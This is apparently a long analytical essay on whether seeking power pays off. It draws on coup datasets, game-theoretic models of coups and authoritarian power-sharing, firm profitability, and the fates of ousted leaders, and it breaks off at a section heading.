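If seeking power usually leaves people worse off, coup plotters should succeed too rarely to justify the risk, and many who succeed should soon lose office, often to their own colleagues. Dominant firms should lose their high profits to newcomers within a few years, and firms that fight price wars should often fail to earn back what they spend.

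A few spectacular winners would not refute this view. When four equal rivals compete for a prize of 1,600, one of them always ends up 1,300 ahead, so the view should be tested against the average result for everyone who entered, including the losers.

The two views differ most clearly on long-serving rulers. Under selectorate theory, their risk of removal should fall as their supporters become more secure. If Wintrobe is right that fear keeps rulers ignorant, even long-serving ones should still be vulnerable to sudden removal, as Ceaușescu was after 24 years in power.

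## The case that it depends on starting position and allies

Jerry Rawlings, a flight lieutenant in Ghana's air force, led a coup attempt on 15 May 1979 and went to jail for it. On 4 June a group of soldiers freed him, and this time the government fell. He handed over to an elected president in September, seized power again on 31 December 1981 and ruled until 2001. His ambitions and Ghana's problems were much the same in May 1979 as in June. The main difference was that in June other soldiers started the revolt and brought him into it.

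Many political scientists who study coups and dictatorships would say that whether seeking power benefits someone depends on his odds, which vary with where he starts and who will act with him. If so, the success rate for all attempts averages cases with very different odds, and a particular officer can learn little from it about his own chances.

### Backing the side that others will back

*Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines why some coups succeed, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Earlier writers had compared coups to battles, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) explains why Singh rejects both comparisons. Plotters and loyalists both want to run the country rather than wreck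 it, so they avoid all-out fighting and usually give up or flee when things go badly. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They backed the side that looked likely to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do and has to guess what that will be. Suppose plotters have seized the presidential palace, and two officers with garrisons outside the capital must choose a side. Both slightly prefer the government. If they choose the same side, that side wins without a fight, but if they split, their men shoot at each other, which is by far the worst result for both.

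| | Second officer backs the government | Second officer backs the coup |
|---|---|---|
| First officer backs the government | 6 each | −10 each |
| First officer backs the coup | −10 each | 4 each |

The outcome is stable when both officers back the same side, whether the government or the coup, because neither can do better by changing sides alone. The coup can therefore succeed even though both officers would rather it failed.

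Let q be the probability one officer assigns to the other backing the coup. His expected payoff is 4q − 10(1 − q) if he backs the coup and 6(1 − q) − 10q if he backs the government, so the coup is the better choice when q is above 16/30, or about 53%. If both officers slightly preferred the coup instead, with the 6 and the 4 swapped, the threshold would be about 47%. Changing their politics moves the threshold by only about seven percentage points, while a convincing report that the army has joined the plotters could raise q from 20% to 80%.

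This is why a radio station can be more useful to coup plotters than a battalion. Officers who hear a national broadcast know that the others have heard it too, which they couldn't know from a private phone call. Game theorists call this common knowledge. A few men can capture a studio, and Singh thinks that what they say there matters a great deal. In his view, they should spend little time justifying themselves and should announce that they have already won. According to allAfrica, Rawlings told listeners on 4 June 1979 that "the ranks have just taken over the destiny of this country" and pleaded with his fellow officers not to stand in their way.

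### Small forces in Ghana

Singh closely studied seven Ghanaian coup attempts between 1967 and 1981, and the last, in December 1981, is hard to explain by military strength. About eight men began it, according to the West African magazine Talking Drums (1983). President Hilla Limann nominally commanded the whole army but failed to mobilise it against them.

Popular grievance is the main rival explanation. In *Ghana's Precarious Revolution*, Brittain describes the same coup as an outburst of rage and despair by ordinary soldiers. Urban workers supported it at once because they were already poor and Limann had accepted a devaluation that would make them poorer. That probably helps explain why so few people defended Limann. But Ghanaians had been angry for years, so anger alone can't explain why Rawlings failed one month and succeeded the next.

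In an earlier Ghanaian coup, the plotters claimed power over the radio before they had secured it. In February 1966 they sent 124 men to seize the radio station in Accra, and only eight got through. Colonel Kotoka announced from there at six in the morning that the army and police had taken over. Resistance was still growing an hour later, but the coup succeeded. These details come from Kwame Nkrumah, the president it removed, who had reason to stress how weak the plotters were. His account appears in Modern Ghana's *Aftermath of the February 24, 1966 Coup*.

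Seizing a radio station isn't always enough. In June 1983 rebels announced on the radio that they had dissolved Rawlings's government, but his forces soon recaptured the station, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Ghanaian council survives apparent coup attempt* reported. One of the rebels, quoted by GhanaWeb (2024), blamed the lack of a single leader and factions that started fighting for their own interests as soon as they sensed power. Also, plotters who are already winning can more easily get on air, so part of the link between broadcasts and success may reflect the strength they already had.

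Orbach also questions Singh's evidence, because seven of the eight detailed cases come from one country and the data start in 1950, which leaves out two coups that Orbach has studied. In the plot against Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow the conspirators while Hitler lived, so the plot collapsed once it was clear he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of the city centre, and some generals sympathised. Then the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered the generals to crush the revolt, and nobody with influence could support it any longer.

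Singh could answer that the emperor's order worked because every officer knew that the others would obey it. That is a good answer, but he would have to concede that ideology helps to determine what officers expect of one another. Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is harder for him to explain. The plotters broadcast from a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Capturing one channel no longer determines what everybody believes when people have many others.

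The theory also explains why starting position matters. A chief of staff can telephone other commanders and be believed, while a captain may first have to seize a broadcasting studio by force. In line with this, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) found in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* that officers from the political elite succeed far more often than other officers, though elite officers may also have more troops and better information about when to strike.

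### When strength frightens allies away

Being powerful can also deter potential allies. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model in which members of a ruling group divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Any faction stronger than the rest of the group can eliminate the others, but its members can't promise not to turn on one another afterwards.

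A group of two never lasts, because the stronger member gets rid of the weaker. Three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are safe together. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker one refuses to take part.

If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, he is stronger than any two of the others combined, so nobody can safely join him in a group of three. But the other three have a combined power of 12, so they can remove him even though he is the strongest, and they are safe with one another once he has gone. The economists who devised the model suggest that this is what happened to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, whose colleagues arrested him within months of Stalin's death in 1953 and had him shot.

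Beria was as powerful after Stalin's death as before it, but he was less safe because the people around him had changed. If Stalin's power was 20, the other four together had 22 and could have removed him, but only with Beria's help. Beria would have refused, because once Stalin was gone the other three could have removed Beria.

### How a ruler outgrows his allies

Stalin had started as one of several leaders, and not the most prominent. Milan Svolik, another political scientist, explains careers like Stalin's with a model of a ruler who shares power with allies and keeps trying to take more of it. His paper *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* distinguishes contested autocracies, where the allies can still credibly threaten a coup, from established autocracies, where the ruler has become too strong for them to do so.

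Svolik expanded the argument in a 2012 book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. It depends on allies having no way to punish a ruler except rebellion. They can't fine him or take him to court for breaking an agreement, and rebelling may get them killed, so they will put up with a small loss.

Suppose a successful rebellion is worth 10 to the allies and a failed one −20. Their present share of power is worth 5, and a rebellion would succeed 80% of the time. Rebelling is then worth 4 on average, less than their present share, so they don't rebel. If the ruler tries to cut their share to 2 in one go, they rebel before he can finish, but they accept a cut to 4.5. Each small cut, such as replacing one army commander, also lowers their chance of success, say by 3 percentage points. After five cuts the chance is 65%, and rebelling is worth −0.5. The allies would now do better to accept nothing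 than to rebel, so the ruler can take the rest of their share.

The allies often can't tell whether the ruler replaced the commander to gain power or for good reasons. They sometimes miss a power grab, and sometimes rebel against a ruler who was keeping his side of the bargain. This uncertainty is why coups happen in the model, and why getting past the threshold takes luck as well as skill.

*And Then There Was One!* (2012), Svolik's book chapter on personal dictatorship, uses Stalin's gradual rise as an example. Stalin defeated Leon Trotsky's wing of the Communist Party, then Nikolai Bukharin's, and later eliminated much of the old revolutionary guard. He died in office in 1953.

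A simple calculation shows what this implies for the length of reigns. Suppose that in any year a ruler who still depends on his allies has a 20% chance of losing power and a 5% chance of becoming established, and that an established ruler has a 5% chance of losing power. These rates are invented. Of 100 new rulers, the numbers still in office would be:

| After | Still dependent on allies | Established | Total in office |
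|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| 4 years | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| 8 years | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 20 years | 0 | 9 | 9 |

*Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern, 2016) reports that in Svolik's data on dictators between 1946 and 2008, the median reign was three and a half years and about 10% lasted twenty years or more. If every dictator had faced the same constant risk of losing power, a median of three and a half years would leave only about 2% in office after twenty.

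The match is weaker evidence for Svolik than it seems, because selectorate theory also predicts that risk falls with time. The figures would look the same if no ruler ever crossed a threshold but some were strong from their first day, because the weak ones would lose power early.

McGovern also objects that Svolik never clearly defines power. Svolik writes as if a ruler could transfer it from an ally to himself, but a purge may just destroy it. McGovern thinks destroying an ally's power can be enough to help the ruler. A disgraced minister loses his friends as well as his post, because being seen with him is dangerous, and the remaining allies find it harder to learn whom they can trust. This connects Svolik's argument to Singh's, because allies who can't find out what the others will do can't coordinate a coup, even if most of them want one.

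Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, argues that purging allies may provoke the coup it is meant to prevent, so a ruler should do it when his rivals are temporarily weak. Some rulers have less need to purge. Sudduth and Bell, in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, found that leaders who overthrow an entire regime with the backing of a strong and loyal coalition are protected from most kinds of forced removal. A general who replaces only his chief inherits the old regime's officers.

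### The firm with lower costs

In business, the most important starting advantage may be low costs. In the 1960s, many economists thought that industries dominated by a few firms were profitable because those firms could keep prices high together. Essential Scholars (2023) recounts that the economist Harold Demsetz began to doubt this after hearing someone claim that General Motors, then by far the largest American carmaker, was the only one making money. If high prices were the cause, its smaller rivals should have profited too.

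The earlier example of a product that costs 20 to make shows the difference.

| | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal rivals compete | 47 | 711 | 711 |
| They agree to keep prices high | 60 | 800 | 800 |
| The first firm cuts its cost to 10 | 43 | 1,111 | 544 |
| The first firm drives out the second | 60 | 1,600 | – |

Collusion raises both firms' profits. Lower costs raise the first firm's profit and its market share, from 50% to 59%, but reduce its rival's profit. Demsetz (1973) found in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* that large firms earned more in concentrated industries than elsewhere, but small firms did not. He concluded that some firms become large and profitable because they are better at making or selling their products. If he was right, a firm's high market share and high profit are not evidence that aggression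 is profitable.

But large firms would also earn more than small ones if they had bullied them, so Demsetz's pattern is stronger evidence against collusion than against aggression. Prices are a better way to tell efficiency from aggression. Peltzman (1977), following Demsetz, argued that if efficiency makes an industry more concentrated, prices should fall, or at least not rise. In the example, they fall from 47 to 43 when the first firm becomes more efficient, and rise to 60 when it gets rid of its rival. Both can happen in the same industry, since a firm with lower costs also loses less in a price war.

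### Telling the three views apart

The claim that everything depends on allies can't be tested if researchers judge support by the outcome, because they can then explain any coup's success or failure by saying that the plotters had or lacked support. They have to measure a person's position before he acts, using facts such as his rank or office. If the claim is right, success should vary widely with position, with some groups well above their break-even chance and others well below it. If seeking power is generally worthwhile, even captains should do better than break even, and if it generally isn't, even generals and sitting presidents should do worse.

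A good test of these theories is what happens when a ruler runs out of money. Under selectorate theory, a ruler who can no longer pay his supporters is in danger however long he has served. Under Svolik's theory, an established ruler can survive the loss of money because his allies no longer have the means to remove him, and he is more likely to leave through death, a popular uprising or a foreign invasion than through a palace coup. If Wintrobe is right, palace coups should remain a serious danger even after decades.

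For firms, the test is how costs and prices changed as one of them came to dominate. If Demsetz is right, dominant firms should have had lower costs or better products before they became dominant, and should lose market share when rivals catch up. If aggression itself is profitable, firms with no such advantage should also have won markets by attacking their rivals, and then raised prices enough to recover the cost.

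## How often coups and self-coups succeed

Plotters who openly try to overthrow a government succeed about half the time. Powell and Thyne counted 227 successes in 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010. By October 2024 the updated list had 245 successes in 491 attempts, still 50%. John Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who helped create the Colpus dataset, give the same proportion for ordinary coups in an article republished by Asia Times.

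Albrecht and colleagues made their own list of military coups and compared it with several others. Most of the rates are close together.

| List | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
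| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers drew on one another's lists. Albrecht and colleagues started from Powell and Thyne's list, dropped 34 of its coups and added 37 others. The Cline Center has taken events from Powell and Thyne, Marshall and Marshall, and Colpus. If all the lists omit the same obscure failed coups, they all overstate the success rate.

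Marshall and Marshall's rate is lower partly because of their one-month rule. Over the same years, Powell and Thyne's list has 235 successes in 475 attempts, 25 more successes than Marshall and Marshall's. Some of those 25 are probably coups whose plotters held power for a week but not a month. Counting all 25 as failures would lower Powell and Thyne's rate from 49% to 44%, so the stricter rule explains at most about half of the gap. The rest comes from the 55 extra attempts on Marshall and Marshall's list.

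### Attempts and plots

The Cline Center's 1,161 events consist of 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 foiled conspiracies. If we exclude the conspiracies, plotters succeeded in 54% of the remaining 880 cases. The success rate is 41% if we count the conspiracies as failures.

The 54% is the better guide for a colonel about to launch a coup, because it measures how often attempts succeed. The lower figure, 41%, is better for an officer who is just starting to plot, since someone may betray the plot before anybody moves. Even 41% may be too high for him, because some plots fall apart without leaving a record. But if governments invented half of the 281 conspiracies, the rate would be 46%.

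Powell and Thyne left out 167 alleged coup plots because nobody had openly tried to take power. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and it is unclear whether they would ever have acted. Counting all 167 as failures would lower the success rate from 50% to 36%.

Whether an event is classified as an attempt or a conspiracy can also change. In 2024 the Cline Center reclassified an attempted coup in Brazil in December 2022 as a conspiracy, so it no longer counts as a failure in the 54% figure but still does in the 41% figure. The Cline Center's figures also include more than officers and officials trying to unseat a leader, because its definition is wider.

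### Officers inside and outside the government

Albrecht and colleagues divided coups by the political position of the officers who led them. Elite officers already have a share in government, such as defence ministers from the military, chiefs of staff, heads of the army or the presidential guard, and members of ruling juntas. Everyone else in uniform is a combat officer. A coup counts as successful if the plotters hold power for ten days.

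Elite officers succeeded in 76% of their coup attempts (146 of 191) and combat officers in 29% (83 of 286), so the average of about 50% describes neither group well.

Albrecht and colleagues classify coup leaders by position rather than rank. They count Gamal Abdel Nasser, a colonel when he led the 1952 coup against Egypt's king, as a combat officer, even though a general, Muhammad Naguib, took part. Nasser was still a colonel when he pushed Naguib aside in 1954, but that counts as an elite coup because he now sat on the junta. Generals took part in 49 combat officers' coups, and 40 elite coups had no general among the plotters.

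In *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) instead sorted the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 by rank. Senior officers were the largest group, although junior and middle-ranking officers led a substantial share and civilians led a small number. Albrecht and colleagues, by contrast, attribute 60% of attempts to combat officers. These findings are compatible because Albrecht and colleagues count a senior officer with no political post as a combat officer. The 76% figure therefore may not apply to generals outside the government.

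The gap between elite and combat officers also explains most of the difference between regions. In sub-Saharan Africa, combat officers led 66% of attempts, and 46% of all attempts succeeded. In Asia, combat officers led 45%, and 56% of all attempts succeeded. If elite officers succeeded 76% of the time and combat officers 29% of the time in both regions, we would expect success rates of 45% in sub-Saharan Africa and 55% in Asia, each about one percentage point below the actual rate.

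Elite officers may succeed more often partly because they are choosier. A defence minister has a comfortable life to lose, so he may wait for a near-certain opportunity while an angry major takes a long shot. But if elite officers were only choosier, they would rarely attempt coups, and they led 40% of the attempts even though a typical army has only a handful of them and hundreds or thousands of other officers. They must also get good opportunities much more often.

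The gap of 47 percentage points may be exaggerated because researchers identify a coup's leaders after it has succeeded or failed. A chief of staff who secretly backs a failed coup can deny it, which leaves the captain who led the troops as the only known plotter. Researchers would then record a failure by a combat officer. It would take many such cases to explain the whole gap, but a few could widen it.

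Civilians who attempt a coup need soldiers to back them. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he couldn't win enough support in the army. Powell and Thyne deliberately include coups started by civilians. They point out that civilians often start a coup alone and the military decides later whether it succeeds, so a list of purely military coups would leave out many failures.

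### Recent coups in Africa

In allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell count 11 successful coups and five failed ones in Africa between 2020 and early December 2025, a success rate of 69%. Powell and Thyne had earlier found a similar rate worldwide, with 12 successes in 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010.

Neither run is strong evidence that coups have become easier. If every attempt had an even chance of success, the probability of at least 12 successes in 18 attempts would be about one in eight, and of at least 11 in 16 about one in ten. People also tend to notice a run after it has happened and start counting from its beginning, which makes it look more unusual than it is.

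Three of the 16 attempts happened in the last three months of 2025. In October, after mass protests by young people in Madagascar, an elite army unit called CAPSAT removed President Andry Rajoelina and installed Colonel Michael Randrianirina.

In late November, senior officers in Guinea-Bissau deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló, days after an election that both he and the main opposition leader claimed to have won. The coup effectively annulled the result. Some allege that Embaló was himself involved, and the Council on Foreign Relations calls it a "ceremonial coup". If he was involved, the officers' success is weak evidence about the chances of overthrowing a president who resists.

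On 7 December, armed men announced on state television in Benin that they had suspended the constitution and taken control. Regional security forces and the Nigerian air force intervened, according to ADF Magazine, and the government was back in charge a day later. The coup failed even though about a third of people in Benin supported army rule by then, up from less than 11% in the survey round that ended in 2013.

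Niger has had both a successful coup and a failed one since 2023. In July of that year General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who commanded the presidential guard, overthrew the president. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought Tchiani's forces in the capital for several hours and lost. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that the losing side included frontline soldiers from the south-west, where insurgents had inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses, and allegedly junior officers. That a guard commander succeeded where frontline soldiers failed fits the pattern that Albrecht and colleagues found, though one country can't prove much. Powell and Thyne provisionally added the 2026 attempt to their list the day it happened and announced that substantial revisions to the data would follow.

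Ben Hammou and Powell argue that plotters learn from coups in other countries but wait to copy them until they have the means and the rewards seem worth the risk. Imitators in Iraq did not succeed until six years after Nasser's Free Officers overthrew Egypt's king. Governments were learning too, and Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered several plots between 1955 and 1969. Singh is sceptical that coups spread between countries in this way and thinks the recent plotters in Africa have drawn more on their own countries' long histories of coups. If Ben Hammou and Powell are right, a run of successes may encourage more attempts but also make them harder, so recent success rates are a poor guide to future ones.

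### Leaders who refuse to leave

Leaders already in office do much better than most people who try to remove them. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, found that 64 of 83 attempts (77%) by leaders to stay beyond their original term succeeded between 1945 and 2023. In Africa, leaders succeeded in 28 of 36 such attempts, while ordinary coups there succeeded about half the time.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
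|---|---|---|
| Allowing re-election | 37 | 26 |
| Removing term limits | 10 | 10 |
| Becoming leader for life | 7 | 7 |
| Delaying elections | 5 | 5 |
| Arranging a one-off extension | 5 | 4 |
| Changing the length of a term | 5 | 4 |
| Moving power to a different office | 4 | 2 |
| Refusing to accept election results | 3 | 0 |
| Ruling through a figurehead | 3 | 3 |
| Cancelling elections | 3 | 3 |
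| Rigging an election | 1 | 0 |

Paul Biya of Cameroon, for example, removed his term limits in 2008. In the same year Vladimir Putin reached the limit on consecutive terms as Russia's president and became prime minister, while Dmitry Medvedev held the presidency for him. Émile Lahoud of Lebanon got three extra years in 2004 under a provision that applied only to him. The table has just one case of rigging because Zhu found rigging hard to verify, although it must be far more common.

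Some of the most blatant methods never failed. Zhu concludes that success depends less on how badly a leader breaks the rules than on how firmly he controls the army, the courts and the legislature. Presidents cancel elections only when they are strong enough to succeed. A leader who refuses to accept defeat is in a worse position, because he usually acts after voters have publicly rejected him, when his allies can see that someone else is about to take over.

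There are too few cases to rank the methods with confidence. If removing term limits worked 75% of the time, ten attempts in a row would still all succeed about one time in 18. If refusing to accept election results worked half the time, three attempts in a row would all fail one time in eight.

Zhu's text and table also differ in two places. For refusals to accept defeat, the text gives one success in four attempts, while the table gives none in three. The text describes President Sukarno's 1963 attempt to become Indonesia's president for life as a failure, but the table shows no failures for that method. An Indonesian assembly gave Sukarno the title, but he lost power a few years later, so whether the attempt succeeded depends on whether success means getting the title or staying in power. Either correction would change the overall success rate by only about a percentage point.

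Zhu's method of counting repeated attempts may matter more. When a leader tried more than once, Zhu combined the details in the case notes, so a later failure may not lower the success rate. Carlos Menem of Argentina secured a constitutional change in 1994 that let him run for a second term, which he won. He then argued that his first term shouldn't count because it began under the old constitution, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in 1999. According to Zhu, Latin American leaders often obtain one extra term but meet much more resistance when they seek another.

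Some of the 83 cases are also mild. Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, for example, gained the right to a second term, served it and left office in 2003. Many such changes go through the legislature or the courts, so they are not self-coups in the strict sense, which requires an illegal move.

A stricter definition doesn't lower the success rate, however. Chin and Wright exclude changes to term limits that follow constitutional procedure, such as the one Evo Morales of Bolivia obtained in 2017. They include illegal attacks on a parliament or a court, even by leaders who aren't trying to extend their terms. Their data contain 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, and more than four in five succeeded.

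Zhu suggests several reasons why incumbents succeed so often. They control the state's money and institutions, can move slowly while they build support, and can often make the change look legal, which gives opponents less to rally against. A president can also sound out his party and generals beforehand and quietly drop the idea if they object, which leaves researchers no attempt to count.

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea apparently skipped that step. On 3 December 2024 he declared martial law against the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, and soldiers tried to enter the assembly building. All 190 members present voted to end martial law, including 18 of the 108 from his own party, and he lifted it within hours. Chin and Wright say that his lack of support from party leaders was very unusual, and that most failed self-coups collapse when military and party elites desert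 the leader. Park Chung-hee in 1972 and Chun Doo-hwan in 1980 carried out successful self-coups in South Korea, when the country had much less experience of democracy.

### Whether the odds are good enough

The break-even rule shows how valuable winning has to be at each success rate. Suppose that not trying is worth 0 and failing is worth −10. Someone with a chance p of success then gains on average only if winning is worth more than

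10(1 − p) / p.

| Who tries | Success rate | Winning must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Combat officers | 29% | 24.5 |
| Everyone in a known plot | 41% | 14.6 |
| Everyone who openly attempts a coup | 50% | 10 |
| Elite officers | 76% | 3.1 |
| Leaders extending their terms | 77% | 3.0 |

Combat officers are a weak case for the view that taking power is worthwhile. For them to benefit from an attempt, the gain from success must be at least about two and a half times the loss from failure, which may include their lives. Power might be worth that much to an officer who keeps it for twenty years, but not to one whom rivals overthrow within months.

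The claim that seeking power usually leaves people worse off is plausible for combat officers but harder to support for elite officers. Elite officers' coups succeed so often that attempting one would leave them worse off on average only if the benefit of winning were less than about a third of the harm from failing. That could be true if most winners soon lose power and end up in prison or dead, and we can't rule it out from success rates alone.

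We would expect the large gap in success rates between officers inside and outside the government if the result depends on starting position. If winning is worth 10 and failing −10, an attempt breaks even at a 50% chance of success, and the two groups' rates are on opposite sides of that figure and far apart. Even within a group, officers who hold back probably have worse odds than those who act.

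A sitting leader's decision also depends heavily on what retirement would be like. If leaving on time is worth 5 to him because he expects a pension and a quiet life, staying on must be worth more than 9.5, rather than 3, to justify the gamble. If he expects a trial and leaving is worth −5, he should gamble even if staying on is worth −3. Zhu cites research by the political scientist Cassani, which found that a wish to avoid accountability was one of the main reasons African presidents tried to overstay.

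## How long power lasts and what happens to those who lose it

From 1919 to 2003, 164 countries had 2,130 leaders, all but 157 of whom had left office by the end of 2003. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) records how they left and what happened to them within a year. About two-thirds had regular exits and about a quarter had irregular ones. The other 9% left because of ill health, including 126 who died of natural causes in office, as Franco did, or about one in sixteen of those who left.

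| How they left | Leaders whose fate is known | Unpunished | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exit | 1,298 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Irregular exit | 473 | 20% | 41% | 22% | 18% |

Being forced out causes part of this gap. Officers who have just seized power have a strong reason to stop the old ruler from rallying his supporters, so they lock him up, drive him abroad or kill him. But rulers who have committed crimes or made many enemies are also the ones who won't leave until they are forced out, and they would be in danger however they left. Assassinations also count as irregular exits, so some of the 18% lost power by being killed.

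Autocrats leave office by regular means much less often than elected leaders do. Frantz and Stein, cited by Zhu, found that coups account for nearly a third of exits in autocracies and regular transitions for just over a fifth. In Svolik's data, about two-thirds of dictators lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those. Tullock was therefore right that a dictator's own officials threaten him more than crowds do.

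### Exile as a punishment or an escape

Four in five leaders who left office irregularly suffered exile, prison or death. About half of those went into exile, so the share falls to about 40% if exile doesn't count as punishment. Goemans's exile category includes leaders who fled of their own accord as well as those the new rulers expelled.

Many exiles have lived well. Good Authority's *Where do ousted dictators go?* (2017) describes how the United States flew Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines to a luxurious exile in Hawaii in 1986. The same year, French and American diplomats persuaded Haiti's Jean-Claude Duvalier to give up power for a life on the French Riviera. Idi Amin went to Saudi Arabia. Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026) says that Bashar al-Assad of Syria, who fled to Moscow, reportedly spends his time on fine dining, luxury shopping and video games.

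Exile is often temporary as well. Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa (2025), in *Life after exile*, followed exiled leaders abroad, on their return and afterwards. They found that a majority eventually returned and resumed power, and they question whether researchers should group exile with prison and execution. *Returning home to politics* (2026) also notes that many deposed leaders return to politics after exile. How good this outcome is depends on how long they waited and what power they regained. Ten years abroad followed by a minor post is much better than prison, but it is still a heavy loss for someone who used to run the country.

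The new government also has a reason not to let the old leader go into exile, since exiled leaders may try to regain power. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch argue in *I'll Be Back?* (2023) that exiled leaders can destabilise their home countries and make conflict there more likely. Marcos organised coup plots from exile but never regained power. David Dacko returned to the Central African Republic and retook power in 1979 with the help of French forces.

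Exile has become harder to get for rulers who presided over mass atrocities. They have been much less likely to go into exile since the late 1990s, when courts began to pursue former leaders across borders, while other dictators go into exile about as often as before. By 2012, fewer than 10% of ousted dictators were going into exile. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003 but later stood trial and is now serving a 50-year sentence. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who faced an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court, fought on in 2011 until rebels killed him. A brutal ruler who loses power today probably faces worse odds than Goemans's figures suggest, because most of those figures come from a time when exile was easier to arrange.

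Some rulers arrange their safety before they leave. A dictator who negotiates a return to democracy can help write its constitution. If the new rules keep his allies strong in parliament, the army or local government, prosecuting him becomes difficult. Pinochet's constitution of 1980 let him stay head of the army for eight years after he gave up the presidency, and then made him a senator for life. A dictator who expects his colleagues to overthrow him may be safest handing over to an elected government on his own terms, but he has to do it while he is still strong enough to bargain.

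### How long coup leaders stay in power

In the Archigos data for 1945 to 2015, 158 of the 308 leaders who took office irregularly (51%) also lost it irregularly. Among leaders who took office by the rules, 213 of 1,472 (14%) lost it irregularly.

Zhu followed 154 leaders brought to power by coups and 60 who had extended their own terms. For the second group, Zhu counted time in power from when the leader's original term should have ended.

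| Still in office after | Coup-installed leaders | Leaders who extended their terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40% | 68% |
| 10 years | 21% | 32% |
| 20 years | 9% | 15% |

The true shares are slightly higher, because some leaders were still in office when the data ended. On average, coup-installed leaders lasted 6.6 years and the others 9.4 years beyond their original terms. The coup group includes everyone who first came to power in a coup, whatever they did later. One example is Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who took over in a bloodless coup in 1987, removed his own term limits in 2002 and ruled until 2011.

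These averages leave out leaders who lasted less than 180 days. Zhu excludes them because they never consolidated power, and including them would make coups look more dangerous for the winners. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of established rulers, but an officer deciding whether to attempt a coup can't know that he will last six months in power. If he relies on the 6.6-year average, he leaves out cases like that of General Gilbert Diendéré, who seized power in Burkina Faso in September 2015, gave it up about a week later and received a 20-year prison sentence in 2019.

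Goemans's estimates, which have no such minimum, show how the danger changes over a ruler's first five years. The table gives an autocrat's average yearly risk of irregular removal, calculated from his estimates for leaders who stay out of international conflicts.

| How the autocrat took office | Year 1 | Years 2–3 | Years 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the rules | 2.6% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Irregularly | 8.9% | 3.6% | 3.4% |

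Rulers who took power irregularly face more danger than those who took it regularly, but nearly all of the extra danger comes in the first year. By the fourth year, the two groups face about the same risk. This fits selectorate theory's claim that new rulers are the most vulnerable, although, as with Svolik's figures, the same pattern would appear if the weakest rulers simply fell first.

The theory fits the evidence less well after the first year, when the risk hardly falls for autocrats who took power irregularly and rises a little for those who took power by the rules. If the risk stays at 3.5% a year, a ruler who has survived five years has about a 30% chance of irregular removal over the next ten. Five years are too few to show whether a ruler becomes secure after two decades, as selectorate theory and Svolik's model suggest, or remains vulnerable, as Ceaușescu did.

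The chance of irregular removal also depends on the type of regime. These are the estimated chances within five years, again for leaders who stay at peace.

| Regime | Took office by the rules | Took office irregularly |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 5% | 8% |
| Presidential democracy | 9% | 14% |
| Autocracy | 14% | 21% |
| Mixed regime | 23% | 33% |
| Transitional regime | 25% | 36% |

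Autocrats are less likely to be removed by force than rulers of countries in transition between systems or of mixed regimes, which combine democratic and autocratic features. Democratic leaders are the least likely to be removed by force, but they are much more likely to lose office by the rules. A prime minister who took office by the rules has an estimated 88% chance of being removed by the rules within five years, although that estimate is very uncertain. Short tenure and personal safety often go together, which researchers can easily miss if they measure a leader's success only by years in office.

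Fear of a violent exit can also lead rulers to gamble. Goemans estimates that an autocrat who took power irregularly can cut his 21% risk of irregular removal to about 12% by starting an international crisis in his first year and winning it. If the crisis becomes a war and he loses, the risk rises to 43%.

Amin tried something like this in 1978. Soldiers loyal to a general he had pushed aside revolted, and some escaped into Tanzania. Amin sent his army after them, and the Tanzanians counter-attacked and drove him from power the following year. A ruler who already expects prison or death may think he has little more to lose by taking such a risk, while a president who expects a quiet retirement has little reason to take it. Estimates of how much winning helps a leader are uncertain, partly because leaders tend to start the conflicts they expect to win.

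### Whether the coup itself shortens a reign

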